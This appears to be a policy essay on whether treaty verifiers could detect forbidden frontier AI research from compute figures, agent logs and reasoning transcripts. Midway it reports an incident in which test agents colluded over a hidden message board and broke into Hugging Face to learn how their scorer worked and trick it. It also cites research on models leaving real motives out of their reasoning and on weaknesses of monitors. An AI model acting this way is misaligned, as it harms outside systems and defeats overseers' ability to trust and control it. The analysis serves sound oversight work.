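Whether a verifier can find research by the size of its jobs depends on how much computation it takes to invent something. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates that about half fit within eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation for every model trained in the original paper, including ablations, and noted the combined speed of the chips.

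Training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, also took roughly 10^21 FLOP, but some famous inventions needed far less. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight P100 chips, an older Nvidia model. Eight H100s would repeat those experiments in about three and a half hours. The paper on AdamW, a widely used optimiser, needed less than half as much compute as the transformer. Agent-0412's ladder used 25 times as much as the AdamW paper.

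Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount of computation. Most of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so checking them doesn't require training a full model. Several still need many chips for a short time. PTD-P, a method of splitting training across a cluster, used hardware equal to about 480 H100s. In a log's chips field, that kind of research would appear as a short job on hundreds of chips, but so would an agent's check of a new cluster before a long job.

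In Barnett's catalogue, 12 of the innovations took more than 10^22 FLOP. Even these might not have needed approval under the draft agreement, because its approval rule applies to single jobs and the catalogue adds together all the jobs in a paper.

The catalogue counts only successful, published work, and only the first paper on each idea. A complete log would also contain failed attempts and follow-up tests, so the real trace of an innovation should be larger than the catalogue suggests. However, the researchers it covers had plenty of chips and no reason to economise. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. The catalogue also leaves out the later stages of training and anything that companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind did not publish.

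The computation used for innovations has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that used a negligible amount. If that growth continued to 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft agreement bans training altogether. But that trend comes from a world without restrictions, and a laboratory trying to avoid notice would have good reason to depart from it.

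### What pays off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones and found that most of the newer components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, improved it by less than a factor of ten at small scale. Their paper starts from the gap between these results and an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

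Researchers ran ladders by training transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of small sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and to reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data, added a factor of 3.7. Together, these changes account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

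The extrapolation is long, because the study's largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction moved the total gain from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, though the two changes still accounted for most of it. The study also ran no experiments on data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests may be behind most of the gains. Forethought thinks the study may understate the role of scale, because it counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each word, as a constant gain of 2, while other researchers have found larger gains that grow with computation.

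### Which research leaves a distinctive trace

The two studies measure different stages, so they don't conflict when one finds that innovation takes little compute and the other that it brings gains only in large jobs. The transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP to invent and brought far larger gains at sizes its inventors had not tried. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, make the same distinction and note that people may first come across methods whose benefits depend on scale in small experiments. In their tests, methods of this type did worse than the standard ones in small models and caught up as the models grew.

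A verifier could therefore easily miss the invention of the next transformer. Measuring how much it helps takes more work. Forethought explains that a method needs testing at only one size if its gain is the same at every size, but at many sizes if the gain changes. Somebody who suspects a large benefit therefore has a reason to test at a series of sizes, and anyone who wants to gain that benefit has to run a large job.

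A ladder of training runs may be too small to detect by its size. Gundlach and colleagues needed only eight old chips and three days to see the gap between LSTMs and transformers widen as the models grew. But small ladders can mislead. An influential 2020 rule for dividing computation between model size and data was wrong partly because it came from small models. The research that replaced it with Chinchilla scaling took about 10^23 FLOP by Barnett's count. A careful laboratory would want larger tests before spending a great deal on a new method, and larger tests are easier to notice.

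Small, steady improvements leave hardly any distinctive trace in the logs. An agent compares two versions of a component at one size and keeps the better one, which looks the same as ordinary product tuning. These improvements are also worth less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the ones they counted give a combined 2.6-fold gain for 2023-sized models. Forethought concludes that if most progress depends on scale, a firm cap on the size of training jobs would do more than people had assumed, and the case for banning research would be weaker.

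Data work may not fit that reassuring picture. Patel and Han found their twelvefold gain at only 10^19 FLOP, and most of the newer datasets they used came from better filtering of the same public collection of web pages. Most of that work is ordinary data processing, which companies do every day for search engines and spam filters, and checking the result takes only a few short training jobs. They caution that the gain might shrink in larger models, which can absorb more low-quality text. If it doesn't, a state could make substantial progress with jobs that look like routine data processing, and its log would contain no ladder and no new training code for a verifier to find.

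## What if one task serves permitted and forbidden ends?

Even if an operator gives the verifier all its code and data and an honest account of why it ran each job, the verdict can be unclear, because the same work can have a permitted aim and a forbidden effect. For instance, a better filter for web text might improve both a spam detector and a frontier model. Four kinds of AI research raise this problem in different ways.

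### Four tasks with two effects

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers from a language model. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. This was safety research by any ordinary standard. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT later that year.

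Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, has since argued that RLHF sped up AI only a little, because training on examples of good answers would have worked nearly as well. Other safety researchers disagree, and if they cannot settle the question years later, a verifier could hardly have predicted the effect in 2017.

Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, can have an even less direct effect. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, small mechanisms that let a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year, a group based at Stanford used tests modelled on induction heads to work out why a competing architecture lagged behind the transformer, and designed a better version of it. A log of interpretability work mostly records agents running a finished model and saving its internal values, so a verifier reading it would have little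 reason to expect a new design.

A method for running models with less computation can serve ordinary cost-cutting, but it can also reduce the computation needed for training. Laboratories train reasoning models by having them attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts. If generating the attempts takes 80 per cent of the computation in a training job (an invented figure), a method that halves the computation needed to generate text cuts the job's total by 40 per cent. The same method lets an operator run more research agents on the same chips. The draft agreement's article on research lists methods for *training* general-purpose systems, but Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban would also have to cover algorithms for inference, which means running a finished model.

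The fourth kind of work is on specialised models, such as medical ones. The draft exempts such work unless it advances general capabilities, but a training method can be reused for other purposes even when the model can't. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a small language model, one H100 chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a benchmark (a standard test). The agents had to find their own data and choose their methods of post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. The seven benchmarks included medical conversation, competition mathematics and coding, and the set-up was otherwise the same for each. *TrainExplorer* (2026) later tested one automated post-training method on all seven. A company could develop such a method for its medical model, and a frontier laboratory could use it for mathematics.

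The specialised model itself may be harmless. One of the agents trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on a test of calling outside functions, against 67 per cent for Google's own post-trained version. Rank and colleagues point out that Google was building a general-purpose model, while the agent was training for that one test. A verifier may therefore need to judge a model separately from the method that produced it.

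### Safety scores that rise with capability

One could sort such work by the benchmarks it improves, counting it as safety research if it raises scores on safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether those benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means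 the rankings are identical, and minus 100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
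| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Refuses harmful requests disguised by an automated method | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. The correlation can also depend on the formula used. One common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent, and another at 20.1 per cent.

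These figures come from comparing finished models, so they can't show a verifier what a particular training method does. More capable models avoid more misconceptions, but teaching a model to avoid them may not make it more capable. A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a project is permitted, since anybody can test a new optimiser on a sycophancy benchmark. The name of a benchmark may reveal little about why a project used it. The GPQA paper suggested using its benchmark to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, while Rank and colleagues used it as a target for making models better at science.

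Ren and colleagues recommended designing safety benchmarks whose scores do not rise with capability. Ren and others followed this advice in 2025 with MASK, which establishes what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. A model can therefore be wrong and still count as honest. According to a participant's summary reproduced in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), honesty on MASK does not improve as models grow.

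Another approach is to keep the model fixed and measure its capability separately before and after safety training. Ren and colleagues were skeptical of relying on researchers to do this voluntarily, because earlier norms of that kind had eroded, but an agreement could require it.

### When agents do the safety research

Chen and colleagues measured capability separately when they had AI agents do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write a short paper describing a method, and train a small open model with it for about half an hour on one H200 chip. A separate evaluator then scored the model,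 and the agent posted the result for the others to build on.

On each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60 per cent of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. The mean falls to zero if even one benchmark score does not improve. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly harmed general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

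For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts and the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

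The safety training did not obviously make the models more capable. General knowledge stayed level or improved for eight of the ten best methods, but instruction-following got worse for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The evaluator passed these methods because its samples were too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. On this evidence, a ban on making models more capable would not have covered the finished models.

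A log of the work would still look much like a log of capability research. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes the usual capability task, in which an agent receives a model, a target benchmark and limited computation, and improves the score by finding data, choosing a method, training and trying again. The agents in the alignment study followed the same loop.

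| Log field | Alignment study (Chen and colleagues) | Capability study (Rank and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters | Open models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters |
| Chips and time | One H200, about 30 minutes per method | One H100, up to 10 hours in all |
| Web searches | Earlier papers and methods | Training data and methods |
| Next step after a score | Change the method and train again | Change the method and train again |
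| Target benchmarks | MASK, HarmBench, MACHIAVELLI and others | AIME, HumanEval, HealthBench and others |

The last row only partly separates the two studies, because both use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Agents in the capability study tried to raise the GSM8K score, while the evaluator in the alignment study used it to check for damage. A verifier would have to see which score guided the next attempt.

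The amount of computation doesn't show which end a task serves either. Half an hour on an H200 at 40 per cent of its peak speed comes to about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, and the draft agreement's threshold for approval is nearly 14,000 times higher. All 1,601 methods the agents proposed would together take about 10^21 FLOP, roughly the median for a single innovation in Barnett's catalogue.

The training methods are no more distinctive. For power-seeking, 95 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model to prefer one answer over another, mostly with a simpler method derived from RLHF. The best method against deception changed only the attention layers, which move information between words, because earlier interpretability research had located factual knowledge elsewhere in the model.

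In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model to 65 per cent on an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The log would show an agent repeatedly training an unreleased frontier model. An inspector enforcing a ban on frontier research would be right to investigate, even though the purpose was to make the model safer.

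### Going by the declared aim

The simplest test is to accept the operator's stated purpose unless something contradicts it. For safety training, this test would allow the alignment study. It would also have allowed RLHF in 2017, because its inventors sincerely aimed to improve safety. A rule meant to stop capability gains would then have allowed work whose effect on capability is still disputed.

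A dishonest laboratory could exploit the same rule by running the loop with GPQA as its target and declaring that it was studying how people might supervise advanced AI. Ren and colleagues already saw companies relabel capability work as safety to help their image, and researchers do the same to win grants. A ban would give both a stronger reason to do so. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this kind of evasion by checking whether quantities fit the declared purpose, but here they would fit.

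Fewer people would face false accusations, and those who did would mostly be people who describe their work carelessly. A university group, for example, might study sycophancy but promise its funder "more capable assistants". An operator that sorts its computing into safety and capability work, as Anthropic does, could at least offer a consistent label.

### Going by the expected effect

A verifier could instead ignore the aim and judge the work by its likely effects. The hospital supplier, for example, needs a new training algorithm for its speech model. If experts expect the algorithm to make frontier models much cheaper to train, the supplier would be in breach under this test, even if it only ever trains speech models.

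The opposite mistake is also likely. A laboratory could develop a method on medical data and show an assessor a modest gain in small models. The assessor might clear the method, which could then turn out to help far more at frontier size, as the transformer did. Scher considers such effects inherently hard to predict.

The assessor could reduce the uncertainty by training general-purpose models at several sizes, with and without the new algorithm. But running such a scaling ladder to find out whether a method helps frontier models is frontier research, so the verifier would be doing the forbidden experiment and would then have to keep the result secret.

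### Permitting the work under conditions

The third option is to treat the work as controlled research, which the draft agreement would monitor. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations register research plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make violations harder to excuse, because forbidden work could go ahead only if the authorities had misclassified the plan or the operator had bypassed registration.

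Suppose a company registers a plan to halve the cost of running its chatbot. The verifier permits the work on condition that the company doesn't use the new method in any training job. Nobody then has to judge the company's motives, because a training job that uses the method breaks the condition whatever its purpose. An inspector can look for the method in the job's code.

This could still catch an innocent engineer who updates a shared software library without noticing that the training code uses it too. A laboratory could also meet the condition yet gain a forbidden benefit by using the savings to run twice as many research agents on the same chips. The verifier could add a limit on those agents, but only if it had anticipated that use.

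Conditions work best when the forbidden effect requires a later action that leaves a log entry. They would be much less effective for interpretability research. Anyone who reads a paper explaining why one design works better than another can use the idea, so the condition that matters is secrecy, which would also keep the finding from other safety researchers.

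## Do an agent's instructions and reasoning reveal its purpose?

AI agents receive their instructions in writing, and most also write out some reasoning before they act, so a verifier judging the purpose of their work need not rely only on the operator's declaration. The centrifuges and chemical reactors that arms inspectors usually monitor produce no comparable record. Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a plant's staff, but a chemist answers after the event and can choose the words carefully, whereas an agent's text dates from the work itself.

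Scher's catalogue includes monitoring the text that models read and write for signs of restricted research. A log of tool calls doesn't contain this text, so an agreement would have to require operators to keep it. They could log a hash of each text, as they do for code, and hand over the text only when the verifier asks for it.

### What the text adds to the log

Agent-0412's scaling ladder, the six training runs with a new optimiser, might come with these texts (all invented):

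| Kind of text | Example | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: the instructions the agent receives | "Compare the two optimisers at these six sizes and fit a curve." | The task, and sometimes the reason for it |
| Plan: the steps the agent lists before it starts | "If the gain grows with size, forecast the saving at 10^24 FLOP." | Work that the agent intended but has not yet done |
| Message to another agent | "Send the fitted curve to the agents preparing the large run." | A link between jobs that share no code or data |
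| Reasoning: what the model writes before each action | "The new optimiser wins at every size, so check whether the gap widens." | Why the agent chose this step |

The plan and the message would help the verifier most. The plan shows that the agent meant to make a forecast at frontier scale, and the message connects the ladder to a larger project, which the action entries could not do. The prompt is much less useful, because anyone comparing two optimisers could have written it. The reasoning explains why the agent tested another size, but not why anyone wanted a better optimiser.

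### Whose purpose counts

An agent, the engineer who wrote its prompt and the company can each have a different purpose for the same training job. Agent-0412's purpose is to find out which optimiser gives the lower loss. (An agent's "purpose" here means the goal that best explains its text and actions, whether or not it experiences wanting anything.) The engineer may want to choose an optimiser before a deadline, and the company may want a stronger general-purpose model. A purpose-based rule would normally be about the company's aim.

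An agent's instructions and reasoning are good evidence of the agent's own purpose and weaker evidence of the engineer's. They may contain nothing about the company's purpose. An operator can split a project into many small tasks, so an agent working on one of them doesn't need to know what the whole project is for, and the engineer may not know either.

An agent's work can also have a forbidden aim that its operator does not share. An engineer might use the company's agents for a private experiment, or an agent might start work that nobody requested. The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence would require each state to ensure that it "prohibits and prevents" restricted research, as quoted by Scher. A state could therefore break the agreement by failing to stop an agent that acted without orders. If the rule were instead about the operator's purpose, the agent's reasoning could reveal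 a forbidden aim without showing that the operator shared it.

### Reading motive from 1,300 transcripts

The purposes diverged in this way at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do and decide what safeguards they needed. The instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

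METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish, among other things, why the agents acted as they did. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments.

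OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, most of which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, according to a later check. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple text search for the agents' message board. METR tested this larger set by drawing 100 messages at random and having an AI agent look for their senders. The agent found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely sender for six more, so METR concluded that it had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. A verifier who receives transcripts selected by the operator would need a similar check, because anyone who read only the first 285 here would have missed most of the relevant activity.

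To study motive, METR took the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read their transcripts and marked every reason for joining that they found:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
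| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed. When the AI readers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for around 60 per cent of agents and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent.

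The agents' beliefs explain why the scorer mattered so much. Many had tasks that could not be solved with the specified flaw. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so another copy of the answers would be little help, while knowing how the scorer worked might let them pass. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Someone who saw only the actions could easily have mistaken the intrusion for a theft of answers.

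METR was fairly cautious about this conclusion, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. It had no time to inspect the classifications behind the table. The AI readers had made several errors that the investigators took a while to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the intrusion, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it read. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. By 10 July, most of the messages were about ways to trick the scorer, which also supports the broad finding that the agents wanted to get past it. The split between 60 and 30 per cent is much less certain, and it covers only agents that joined in one hour, not all 700.

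### Where OpenAI's account differs

In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI also concluded that the agents were trying to pass the evaluation and that impossible tasks drove much of their behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Both reports found little sign that the agents tried to deceive people.

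On motive, OpenAI's report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) gave much the same explanation in July, before METR's investigation. The 89 agents that showed an interest in solutions or records give this explanation some support, and METR found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. The reports also seem to disagree about whether agents managed to falsify any of the tool-call records that investigators later read, though METR found no sign that the agents tried to doctor their written reasoning.

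The two reports are not fully independent. OpenAI drew on METR's findings and could remove non-public information from METR's report before publication. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR print only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. A verifier should expect operators to guard raw reasoning at least as closely as their code.

The disagreement over whether the agents mainly wanted answers or information about the scorer would matter little under an activity-based rule against breaking into other companies' computers. There is also little doubt that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where HF stands for Hugging Face. But if a verdict had depended on what the agents mainly wanted, the investigation would not have settled it, even with about $400,000 in computing credits for the AI readers. According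 to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

### Does the written reasoning mention the real reasons?

METR could count only the motives that agents had written down. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested how much models leave out of their written reasoning. They gave a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards one answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, or an answer key in the question's hidden data. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

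Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. For hints that involved misconduct, such as using information from unauthorised access, the rates fell to 20 and 29 per cent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it omitted the hint, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer marked by a hint. The model learned to choose that answer on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

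These hints were very easy to use, and a model can follow one without writing anything about it. Later in 2025, METR repeated the test with hints that needed several steps of reasoning, and the models nearly always wrote the steps out. Research on a new optimiser takes far more reasoning than that, so a verifier can expect an agent's reasoning to show fairly well *what* it is trying to do. But the reason behind the task, like Anthropic's easy hints, can influence an agent's choices without appearing in the text.

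The July transcripts were a less artificial test, and the agents' reasoning in them was often frank. OpenAI now runs automated monitors that read its agents' reasoning, and it claims they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI is judging its own monitors with hindsight, on agents that discussed their plans openly. Later models may be less open. In September 2026 OpenAI said the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released that month, was harder to monitor. A rate measured on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or on the July agents may therefore be a poor guide to the models an agreement would cover.

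### How much weight a stated reason can bear

An engineer's prompt asking for a cheaper way to train the company's next general-purpose model would be strong evidence of purpose, because the engineer is in a position to know it. An agent's own remark that its work is for such a model would be weaker evidence, because the agent may be guessing and may be wrong. The July agents, for example, acted for days on a false belief about how OpenAI would score them.

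In the earlier example, finding a scaling ladder raised the probability of frontier research to 17 per cent. Suppose that agents on frontier projects mention the forbidden aim 25 per cent of the time, a figure borrowed from the Claude experiment only for illustration, and that agents on other projects mention such an aim by mistake 1 per cent of the time. A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises the probability to about 83 per cent. If the agent gives only a harmless reason, the ratio is 0.75/0.99, or about 0.76, and the probability falls only to 13 per cent.

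If the operator tells its agents the real aim in only half of its frontier projects, and agents on the others never mention it, the rate of mentions drops to 12.5 per cent. A mention would still raise the probability that a project is forbidden from 17 to about 72 per cent, enough to justify demanding the code and questioning the engineer. A harmless reason would lower it only to 15 per cent, because most agents on forbidden projects would give one too.

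## How accurately can AI research be picked out of work records?

The rates in the examples so far are invented. No published test appears to measure how often a person or a program can tell frontier research from other AI work from agents' records alone. The closest measurements come from a frontier laboratory that classified its own work.

### A laboratory rates its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. To answer the first question, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal documents and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress.

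The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic calls "leads". Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

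The scale measures who did the work, not what the work was for. If an engineer types one sentence and agent-0412 runs the whole scaling ladder, the work is AL4 whether the engineer works for a frontier laboratory or a hospital supplier. So the 26 per cent figure is not an estimate of how much frontier research a verifier could find. It does show what classifying research involves, because Anthropic drew on messages and documents that a log of tool calls doesn't contain, and had every reason to read them correctly.

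The main weakness is that Claude did much of the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, and that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements. If the rater makes mistakes at a known rate, anyone can work out what they do to the total:

reported share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share)

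Here s is the fraction of AL4 work that the rater correctly labels AL4, and f is the fraction of other work that it wrongly labels AL4. If s were 90 per cent and f were 10 per cent, a reported AL4 share of 26 per cent would mean a true share of 20 per cent.

The February figure suggests that f was lower than that. A rater with an f of 10 per cent would have reported at least 10 per cent in February even if Claude had led nothing, but the reported share was under 1 per cent. This assumes that Anthropic rated both months the same way. The February figure is also weaker evidence about f in August, when far more of the work must have been close to the line between AL3 and AL4.

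A verifier who knows that one rating in ten is wrong can make a fair estimate of the total but can't tell which ratings are wrong. Because a compliance finding is about a particular project, the error rate can't be used to correct it.

### Where the safety line fell

Anthropic also sorted its computing into safety and capability work, a distinction that safety researchers dispute. In a sample week from 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the computing power for research driven by AI.

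The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that computing that advanced safety and capability equally counted as capability work, which is why Anthropic calls the figures conservative. If a tenth of the computing had served both equally (an invented figure), counting it as safety work instead would have raised the safety share from 6 to 16 per cent. An operator under a ban would presumably prefer that rule, and even two honest raters could differ by that much unless the agreement told them how to treat ties.

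### METR's reading of the evidence

Outside reviewers have also examined Anthropic's assessments of its own research. METR reviewed the section on the dangers of automating research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on its models, with access to a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

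METR had been more critical of the February report, which argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though it did not dispute the access METR had received.

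METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. These specialists had the company's cooperation and far more evidence than a log would provide. Their question was broader than whether one project broke a rule, but a verifier should still expect some records to remain ambiguous after a careful reading.

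Before the assessment was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A verifier enforcing a research ban would have even more reason for secrecy, because publishing a forbidden method to prove that somebody used it would spread the method. Other governments might then have to accept a finding without seeing the evidence for it.

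### A billion decisions and fifty cases

Anthropic's oversight figures indicate how much material a verifier would have to read. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent can carry it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

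A separate system reads transcripts afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Mint reports that the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, go to people.

Business Today reports one to two flags per 1,000 transcripts, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week, or between two and five per transcript, but an agent working on a training script makes many more decisions than that. Either the second system also reads transcripts from other agents, or a "transcript" is a short stretch of an agent's work. An agreement would have to define "transcript", because an operator could halve its rate of flags by cutting every transcript in two.

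People could not read much more of what AI agents produce than they already do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

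None of these figures measures accuracy, which would require knowing how many of the flagged transcripts, and how many of the unflagged ones, contained real misconduct. The monitors also have an easier task than a treaty verifier would, because trying to copy a password is suspicious in itself, while training a small language model is not.

### Reading the meters

If a state refused to let foreign inspectors read any of this text, they could try to classify the work from power draw, memory use or traffic between chips, none of which reveals code.

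Researchers have studied this technique as a way to help computing centres run more efficiently. In 2022, Tang and colleagues at MIT released a labelled collection of jobs from the university's supercomputer, with readings of processor and memory use, and challenged others to identify from the readings which kind of neural network each job was training. The supercomputer's users had no reason to make one kind of job look like another.

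Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged it "likely difficult" to classify computing jobs from measures such as power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. It might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then match the data centre's readings to jobs they had identified. However, the operator could change how it ran its jobs after the inspectors left.

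Even a meter that could always distinguish training from inference would not separate the six jobs in agent-0412's ladder from the hospital supplier's weekly update, because all of them are training. The meter would be enough to verify compliance with a ban on all training in a given building, but few agreements would go that far. Reinforcement learning might also be hard to classify, because the chips can spend most of a single training job generating text.

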